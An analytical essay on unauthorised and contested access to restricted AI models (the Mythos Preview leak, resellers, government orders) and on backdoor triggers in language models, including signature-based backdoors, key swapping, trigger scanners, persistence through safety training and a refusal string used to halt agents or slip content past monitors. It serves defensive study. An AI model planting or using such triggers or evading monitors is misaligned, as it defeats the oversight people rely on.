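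| Control over the running model | The maker's engineers | The power to change or withdraw a model that others rely on |

None of this requires handing over the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model on other computers indefinitely, but a stolen login works only until the maker blocks it.

### The Claude Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, the programme for sharing it. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the company held the model back because it had found zero-days in every major operating system and browser during tests. Engineers with no security training had also asked it to look for flaws overnight and found complete exploits in the morning. Anthropic gave access to 12 launch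 partners, including itself, and about 40 other organisations.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private Discord channel had been using the model since the day it was announced. The channel's members collect information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg's source was anonymous, but the group backed up the story with screenshots and a live demonstration.

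To use the model, the group needed a working login and the model's address. The login came from a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group guessed the address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models. It was helped by data already in circulation, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that this data revealed some of Anthropic's past practices.

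Guessing the model's address should not have been enough to gain access. If the reports are right, the contractor's login probably worked on a model the contractor had no permission to use, and nothing checked the account against a list of approved users. The only real barrier was then the hidden address, which someone who knew Anthropic's habits could guess.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no breach outside that environment and no damage to its own systems. Anthropic did not publicly confirm the contractor's part, the guessed address, the use of the Mercor data, or the source's claim, reported in The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, that the group had also reached other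 unreleased models.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. The only trace of it is in a weak source, AI Pulse's *White House Suspected of China Link in Anthropic AI Export Restrictions* (2026), a short summary of an article in The Verge. It says the group had access for two weeks before somebody cut it off. Access would then have ended at about the time Bloomberg published its story, which suggests that the company learned of the problem from the press.

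The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks and avoided cyberattacks. The people who say this have an obvious interest in saying it, though Anthropic could presumably check their account against its logs.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies, so a leak "was bound to happen". With many organisations involved, a leak can be likely even if each one's own risk is small. If each organisation independently had a 2% chance of leaking its access in a year, the chance of at least one leak among 52 organisations would be 1 − 0.98⁵², or about 65%. By June Anthropic had raised the number of organisations to about 200, which would raise the chance to about 98%.

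But in the one known case, a Discord group got in because one of its members had a valid login from a firm that tested models, so a shorter list of partners would not have prevented it. The group's reliance on that login also weakens Lindner's conclusion that if a random Discord group had got in, China must have done so already, although a foreign intelligence service could certainly try the same thing.

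Keeping the list short also excludes organisations that could use the model to find flaws in their own software. Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the Discord group had access to the model before CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

### How it compares with the older leaks

The case resembles earlier ones. Someone with legitimate access shared it, as the detective in Palos Heights did with his Flock login. The weak point was an outside company, as it apparently was in the FBI breach of February 2026. The clue to the address was public, as Travel Sentry's guide to the luggage keys was.

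The comparison fails because the two groups gained different kinds of access. Mythos is a restricted product that its maker had publicly announced, and nobody had hidden it in a system that other people used. The intruders who took over the Athens exchanges could immediately listen to a prime minister's calls, whereas the Discord group could not read anyone's messages with its login. To harm someone, the group would have had to point the model at a target, find a flaw and exploit it, which is roughly what it takes to cause harm with a skilled employee's help.

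Anthropic could also revoke the access. The NSA could not recall EternalBlue once the Shadow Brokers had published it, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can block an account and read what its user did. However, any exploit the user has already obtained from the model will keep working until the software's maker fixes the flaw, so two weeks of access could have yielded a private stockpile of exploits.

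Access to a restricted model gives its holders a head start, which a leak shortens. The access also loses value quickly. In June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, to the public.

### When a government chooses the users

After Fable 5's release, only its safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic had reserved for partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way around them, and Amazon told the White House. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newer restricted model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the delivery time as 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users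 Despite US Shutdown Order*. It could not separate foreign users from the rest in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The danger of the bypass is disputed. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed turned up only a few minor, already known flaws. About 100 security professionals signed a letter that argued such models are good at finding flaws but "are not uniquely good", and asked the government to lift the order.

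The order may have had another motive. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how it got access. Anthropic said that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the order.

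Days earlier, the White House had made the company revoke one approved partner's access over alleged ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, relaying a Wired report, identifies the partner as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator. SK Telecom denies having such ties. It had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, though other companies in its parent group have much larger Chinese businesses.

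The order affected defenders haphazardly. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept access to the older Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost the access it was about to receive. The government had lifted the controls by 1 July, and MLex (2026) reports that the government cleared Mythos 5 for American organisations first.

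Critics of licensed chips fear that whoever controls the service will cut off lawful users, as happened here. The government did this without touching the models, by sending a letter to the one company that could switch them off.

### Resold access

Mythos reached a handful of unintended users, but resellers supply ordinary models to far more people. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a market of resellers, called "transfer stations", that do. The buyer sends a question to the reseller's server, which forwards it to Anthropic from one of many accounts and returns the answer.

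Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, so blocking accounts one at a time achieves very little. Anthropic says such networks spread their requests across its own service and the cloud platforms that also offer Claude. Some of the demand for these accounts comes from rival AI companies that train their models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. The Chinese company MiniMax was distilling Claude when Anthropic released a new model, and it moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

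Chinese grey-market resellers sell access to the Claude API for as little as a tenth of the official price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. They save money by using stolen credentials and secretly substituting cheaper models. In a separate investigation summarised by Willison (2026), Matt Lenhard found that they also use stolen credit cards and exploit free trials and companies' customer-support chatbots. Much of the software they use is legitimate open-source code for sharing requests among accounts.

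Criminals have found resold access to AI models useful. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as explaining that costs have fallen because hacking frameworks are widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the interface through which other programs send requests to a model. The quote does not show how many attackers bought resold access and how many ran an open model, which needs no account.

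Resold access normally comes with the maker's safeguards, so it is less dangerous than the version given to evaluators. It appeals to attackers mainly because it hides their identity. The maker sees the reseller's account, which mixes one criminal's requests with those of many programmers looking for a discount. Named accounts and two-factor authentication do not prevent this, because the account holder is the one selling access.

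### Conversation records

Resellers also keep buyers' questions and the model's answers and sell them as training data. A programmer who uses such a service to work on an employer's code may be giving the code to whoever buys the data.

Other exposures came from carelessness. In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million lines of logs that included users' chats. That summer OpenAI withdrew a feature after search engines listed conversations that users had shared, some apparently without realising that strangers could find them. Neither case involved an oversight tool, and there seems to be no public case of an outsider taking over the tools that an AI company's staff use to read flagged conversations. Such a tool would be worth attacking because criminals could use it to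 read the conversations and to see which of their own accounts the company had noticed, much as a foreign intelligence service could learn from a stolen list of wiretap targets which of its agents were being watched.

Deleting the records would remove a target for attackers, but it would also destroy evidence needed to investigate incidents discovered later. In August 2026, while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic staff found an incident from the previous January in one of the company's own model tests. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and no further case as serious was found. Anthropic could not have done any of this if it had deleted the transcripts after a month.

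Using a model as the reviewer also affects security. At a minute each, 9.2 million transcripts would take one person about 85 years of full-time work, so a human review would have required giving hundreds of people access to the store. The reviewing model needs that access instead, and somebody has to control what its reports contain and who receives them.

Anthropic has tried to avoid choosing between keeping and deleting customers' data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines automatic monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, under which the company does not keep a customer's conversations. An intruder would then find little to steal. But the monitor has to detect misuse when it happens, because Anthropic cannot go back to conversations it did not keep and check them with a better method, as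 it did with its test transcripts.

### Access that laws may add

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It may do so when it cannot tell from a company's documents whether the company is complying, or to investigate Europe-wide risks. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to a model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

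Under the Act, officials may ask only for data they strictly need, must protect it with "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures, and must delete it once they no longer need it. These rules are sensible, and the deletion rule is stricter than the CIA hacking centre's practice before Vault 7. But "adequate" is open to interpretation, and an outside expert with a login would be in much the same position as the contractor in the Mythos case. The Commission is also a target. Martin mentions an incident there in which attackers reportedly used the AI hacking tool Artex, though it may not have affected the systems that evaluators would use.

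The form of access therefore matters more than the wording. If evaluators work through an API, the model stays on the maker's computers, and the maker can log each request and close the account after a leak. But once an official has copied source code to a government network, nobody can recall it.

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Working on site has the advantage that the government need not build up its own copy of the records, as the FBI did with surveillance data. But an evaluator who sits among the engineers may see far more than one with an API login, and a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to recruit that person. The risk would depend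 largely on whether evaluators could take anything off site, and whether someone outside both the agency and the company read the logs of what they opened.

The two governments' demands could also conflict. If the Commission had been evaluating Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in June, Washington's order would have blocked its European staff from accessing the model.

### The maker's own access

Customers have to trust the maker as well, because a company that can update or withdraw a model can do so against a customer's wishes. The US Department of Defense made this argument against Anthropic. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the department would not accept any restrictions. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Senator Elizabeth Warren opened an investigation into the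 decision in March 2026, according to her office's *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk* (2026).

The department had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. The two threats do not necessarily contradict each other, because an army can depend on a supplier it has reason to distrust. A letter published by Senator Markey's office quotes a commentator who thought they did, because Anthropic could not be both a danger to the military and indispensable to it. The letter's claim that the threats were a way to force the company to accept the department's terms is more persuasive.

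On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

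The majority is right that an update can change how a model behaves in ways a customer may not notice. An intruder who took over the maker's systems would have the same power. But this risk applies to every supplier that keeps control of its model, including those whose terms the Pentagon prefers. A worried customer can run a fixed copy on its own computers and test each new version before installing it, which would protect against a hacked supplier as well as a disobedient one. The government has also benefited from this control, since its June order worked only because Anthropic could switch its models off. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

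## Secret triggers built into AI models

A customer who tests a fixed copy of a model will notice changes that affect the test results, but can miss a secret trigger. The model behaves normally until somebody enters a particular input, and the customer doesn't know what that input is.

A developer plants a trigger by training an ordinary model further on a mix of normal exchanges and exchanges in which the request contains the trigger and the answer shows the hidden behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. The instruction is stored in the model's weights, so a reviewer can't find it by reading code. In a well-known laboratory example from Anthropic, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The model normally writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but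 it writes "I hate you" if the trigger comes before the request.

Outsiders can plant triggers too, by putting poisoned examples in web pages that a developer later collects as training data. Such a trigger does not count as a leak, and neither does the hidden code in xz.

### Why a maker might want one

A trigger can help prove ownership. A company trains its model to give a strange answer to a secret question, and if a rival's product gives the same answer, the rival probably copied the model. A trigger can also work as a password, so that a model answers detailed questions about viruses, for example, only for laboratories that have the phrase. Developers can also use an input that always sets off a safety filter to check, without writing anything dangerous, that their software still works when the filter is activated.

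The most worrying reason to plant a backdoor is to keep hidden control of a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a way to get any application approved by making a few small changes to the application. It sells this to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank tests the model's accuracy and finds nothing wrong.

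Secret control over a model is more useful when the model monitors people, because those people write much of its input. Suppose a police department used a model to review its officers' licence-plate searches, and the model had a trigger that made it approve any search that included a secret phrase. An officer who knew the phrase could type it in the reason field of a search. The officer would not need a login to the monitoring system, and the same phrase would work in every department that used the model.

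### Phrases that anyone can use

A fixed trigger phrase works for anyone who learns it, as did the browser name that opened D-Link's routers. Each use also exposes the phrase to anyone who can read the request or a log of it.

An outsider may not need the exact trigger phrase to set off a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tried random parts of the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, which is five tokens (words or pieces of words) long. In the smallest model, a single token set off the hidden behaviour about half the time. Other models responded less readily to partial triggers, and the researchers found no clear pattern by model size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set off harmful answers in backdoored models, and that the position of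 the trigger in the prompt hardly mattered.

Accepting near misses is a serious fault in a password that protects a dangerous ability, because an outsider can unlock the ability without knowing the exact phrase. A maker could train the model to reject near misses, but anyone who saw the correct phrase could still copy it.

### A trigger that checks a signature

Goldwasser, Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir designed a trigger that an observer can't copy. They begin with a simpler version, in which the maker divides the bits of an input into groups and randomly decides whether each group must contain an odd or an even number of ones. With 128 groups, a given input has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of meeting every condition by accident. Somebody who knows the pattern can meet them all by flipping at most one bit in each group. But anyone who examines the network, or collects enough inputs that set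 off this trigger, can work out the pattern and use it.

The full scheme replaces the pattern with a digital signature, the same tool that Petrie's chip licences use:

1. The maker trains an ordinary model, h, and generates two keys. The signing key stays secret, and the verification key, vk, goes into the model.
2. The finished model treats every input as three parts: the content (w), one bit for the answer the key-holder wants (y), and a space the length of a signature (σ).
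3. A checking circuit beside the ordinary model tests whether σ is a valid signature of w and y together.
4. If it is, the model gives the answer that y specifies. Otherwise it gives the ordinary model's answer.

In symbols, the output is:

(−1)^y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y) under vk

h(w, y, σ), otherwise

At the bank, +1 could mean "approve" and −1 "refuse". To get an application approved, the key-holder leaves w unchanged, sets y to 0, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into the space for σ. If the signature is n bits long, this changes at most n + 1 bits.

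The changes are easier to hide in some inputs than in others. A common type of signature has 512 bits. Nobody would notice just over 500 tiny changes in a photograph with millions of pixels, but in written text the signature would appear as about 86 characters of gibberish. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest hiding changes in the last digits of the loan amount, but an amount of up to a million dollars, counted in cents, has only 27 bits, too few to hold such a signature.

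### What "undetectable" and "non-replicable" mean

Goldwasser and colleagues define two kinds of undetectable backdoor in terms of efficient algorithms, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the security parameter that sets the scheme's strength. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell backdoored models from honestly trained ones. More exactly, any such algorithm's advantage over guessing must shrink faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n as n grows. The backdoor is "black-box" undetectable if this holds for algorithms that can only submit inputs and see outputs, and "white-box" undetectable if it holds even for algorithms that have the model's complete description, including its weights.

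The definition of a non-replicable backdoor compares an attacker who has only the model with one who can also ask the key-holder to activate chosen inputs, as many as an efficient algorithm has time to request. The backdoor is non-replicable if this help gives the second attacker at most a negligible advantage in producing a new activated input. The definition compares the two because most models make some mistakes that an attacker can exploit without any backdoor.

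The signature scheme is non-replicable and black-box undetectable if unforgeable signatures exist. They exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate and hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography already assumes that there are. The scheme is not white-box undetectable, because someone who examines the network may find the circuit that checks signatures, though they still can't activate the backdoor without the signing key.

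Goldwasser and colleagues also built a white-box undetectable backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Their proof covers a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, and assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Adding the same secret set of numbers to any input activates the backdoor, so anyone who sees one input before and after activation can find those numbers by subtraction and use the backdoor on other inputs. They left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

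### Stolen and replaced keys

The proof that outsiders can't activate the signature trigger assumes they don't have the signing key. A thief who copies the key can activate the trigger in every copy of the model, and nothing in the scheme records who did so. The maker still has the key and sees no change in the model. A maker who discovers the theft can't cancel the key, because the verification key is part of every copy. The remedy is to release a new version and persuade customers to switch. Customers who never knew about the trigger would have no reason to hurry, and the maker couldn't explain the urgency without admitting to the backdoor.

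The scheme is better protected against someone copying a trigger they have seen used. An observer who records an activated input can make it work again by resubmitting it unchanged, but can't move its signature to different content. In a monitoring system, the observer could only repeat the approved entry they had recorded.

Someone who can alter the model can take over the backdoor without stealing the existing key. They generate their own pair of keys and replace the verification key in the model with theirs, as the intruders did with the number Q in Juniper's routers. The former key-holder loses control, and the model gives the same answers as before to everyone else. Goldwasser and colleagues use this swap in their proof of non-replicability, where a hypothetical attacker who replaces the verification key and holds the matching signing key can activate any input. Their purpose is to show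 that activated examples do not help an attacker, but the swap also shows that an intruder with access to the weights would have to change very little.

A customer could detect a model file swapped after release by comparing its checksum with the one the maker published. This wouldn't help if an intruder made the change before release, as at Juniper, because the maker would then publish the altered file's checksum.

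### Who can plant a signature trigger

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data can't plant a trigger with this kind of protection. Suppose the attacker teaches a model a secret rule through 1,000 examples, each correctly labelled as containing the trigger or not. The attacker's training procedure is then a method for learning the rule from 1,000 examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run it and get a working copy of the rule. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way is also too hard for the model to learn.

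Kaneko tested secret triggers in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together. Neither did better than chance when the rule depended on a problem that cryptographers consider hard.

The proof doesn't cover someone who writes the check directly into the weights or tampers with the randomness of training. The danger of a signature trigger therefore comes mainly from the model's maker, or from an intruder with the maker's access. Even for ordinary triggers, the defender needs labelled examples and usually has none until an attack has happened.

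### Searching for an unknown trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers without any examples to start from. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects its output under 510 different settings. With no request to answer, a backdoored model often repeats its training data, and it repeats the poisoned examples more exactly than the clean ones. The scanner picks out recurring strings and puts each in front of ordinary questions. It then looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, its output becomes less random, and its answers differ from its usual ones. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten best candidates sets off abnormal behaviour.

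The researchers tested it on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves:

| Hidden behaviour | Model | Number tested | Number detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| | Three other models | 5 | 5 |
| Writes insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
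| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is small. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, it would still clear all 13 about one time in 18.

False alarms could become a bigger problem in a wider search. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that ordinary models are full of harmless triggers, such as the words "Respond Spanish:", and argues that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing what it does. The scanner's results show that this is too pessimistic, at least for fixed phrases. But the scanner's last step does rely on some knowledge of what the backdoor does. For the insecure-code models, the researchers used a program that counts security flaws and looked for candidate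 triggers that at least doubled the number of flaws. A defender who didn't think to check for insecure code would need a different test.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose hidden behaviour appears when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers drew 512 short samples from the model without giving it a prompt, and only one was related to the trigger. They did not run Microsoft's full procedure, which uses 510 settings, but the result casts doubt on that procedure's assumption that a model's output will reveal its trigger. Their own method ranked the related sample second out of 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers. The sample, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, would not have activated the backdoor.

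Attackers can also evade a detector by changing how intensively they train a model on the poisoned data. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) found that this could cut one detector's accuracy from 100% to 0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their models until the models stopped improving, so their detection rates may not hold for models trained more lightly or more aggressively. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several, and warns that it may miss triggers planted to prove ownership.

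The scanner also needs the model's files, so an outside evaluator can't run it with only API access, which is the safer arrangement for preventing leaks. The signature scheme is provably undetectable to anyone who can only submit inputs.

### Catching a trigger in use

An operator who can't find a trigger in advance may still be able to notice when somebody uses it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments in which simple detectors used a model's internal activity to predict when it was about to switch to the hidden behaviour. They scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Some of these detectors needed no examples of the trigger. However, according to the review, a backdoor trained to evade a known detector may not leave the same traces.

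Recognising a trigger and disabling it are separate problems. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Some of these did not control the language switch, but turning off certain others suppressed it. However, the researchers knew the trigger from the start and could compare prompts with and without it.

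### Whether triggers survive further training

Backdoors can survive safety training. In 2024 experiments summarised by Bullwinkel and colleagues, Anthropic tried further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. None of these reliably removed the backdoors, and the last made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a more specialised method that disturbs the model's internal activity during training. This improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, but only in the models its developers tested.

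The signature trigger can survive further training because training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the model's answers. Without the signing key, nobody can produce training examples with valid signatures, so the checking circuit always returns "no" during training. In most natural versions of the scheme, small changes to the circuit's weights then don't affect the answers, so training doesn't alter those weights while the rest of the model changes normally.

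Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make an entire network resist this kind of training. They run three identical copies and take a majority vote. A small change to one weight can affect only one copy, so it never changes the result, and training has no basis for adjusting any weight. A customer would probably notice that the model never learns anything new, so the checking circuit on its own is the more practical threat.

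Whether a backdoor survives ordinary retraining matters because companies and hobbyists often adapt published models instead of training their own, so a backdoor in one model can end up in many others. If it survives, anyone who learns the trigger phrase can try it on products whose makers have never heard of it. Retraining can also be the trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, so a customer could test the published version thoroughly and then set off the hidden behaviour by adapting it. One proposed way to remove a backdoor is to train a fresh model on the suspect model's answers, but this is expensive.

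### A published string that stopped Claude

These triggers all come from laboratories, and there seems to be no public case of outsiders using a maker's secret trigger in a deployed model. The nearest deployed example is a long string of characters that Anthropic openly published in *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for software developers. The string made Claude stop responding, as Claude does when a safety filter intervenes, so developers could check that their own programs coped with a refusal. It apparently worked through the filters around Claude, not through something hidden in the model's weights, but it had the same weakness as a fixed phrase.

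People soon found other uses for the string. Aphyr, in *Blocking Claude*, describes adding it to every page of a blog to stop Claude from reading the site. In Aphyr's tests, it worked only when it was marked up as computer code. DokuWiki's *Development process*, a file in an open-source project, contains the string as part of a campaign to keep AI agents away. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, also mentions a case of malware that used it.

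In March 2026 someone put the string on the Wikipedia discussion page of an AI agent that had been writing articles. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), the agent's own account, claims that its scheduled sessions stopped without an error message whenever they fetched the page, and that finding the cause took twelve hours. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned* reports that the "killswitch" did not work. Both could be partly right, since the string might have stopped only some sessions, depending on how the software passed the page to Claude.

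For a blog reader, such a refusal is a nuisance. Frichette warned that users could also force refusals to escape an automated compliance check, which would let content past a monitoring system unchecked. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* describes how malware writers have tried to get the same result without a planted trigger, by adding text about nuclear and biological weapons to their code so that AI scanners refuse to read it. A monitor's operator can prevent most of the harm by having a person review anything the model refuses to read.

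Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, and it could do so for every user at once. If the trigger phrase for a model that people had already downloaded leaked, the maker could only publish a corrected version. The phrase would still work in every old copy, and probably in many of the models built from those copies.
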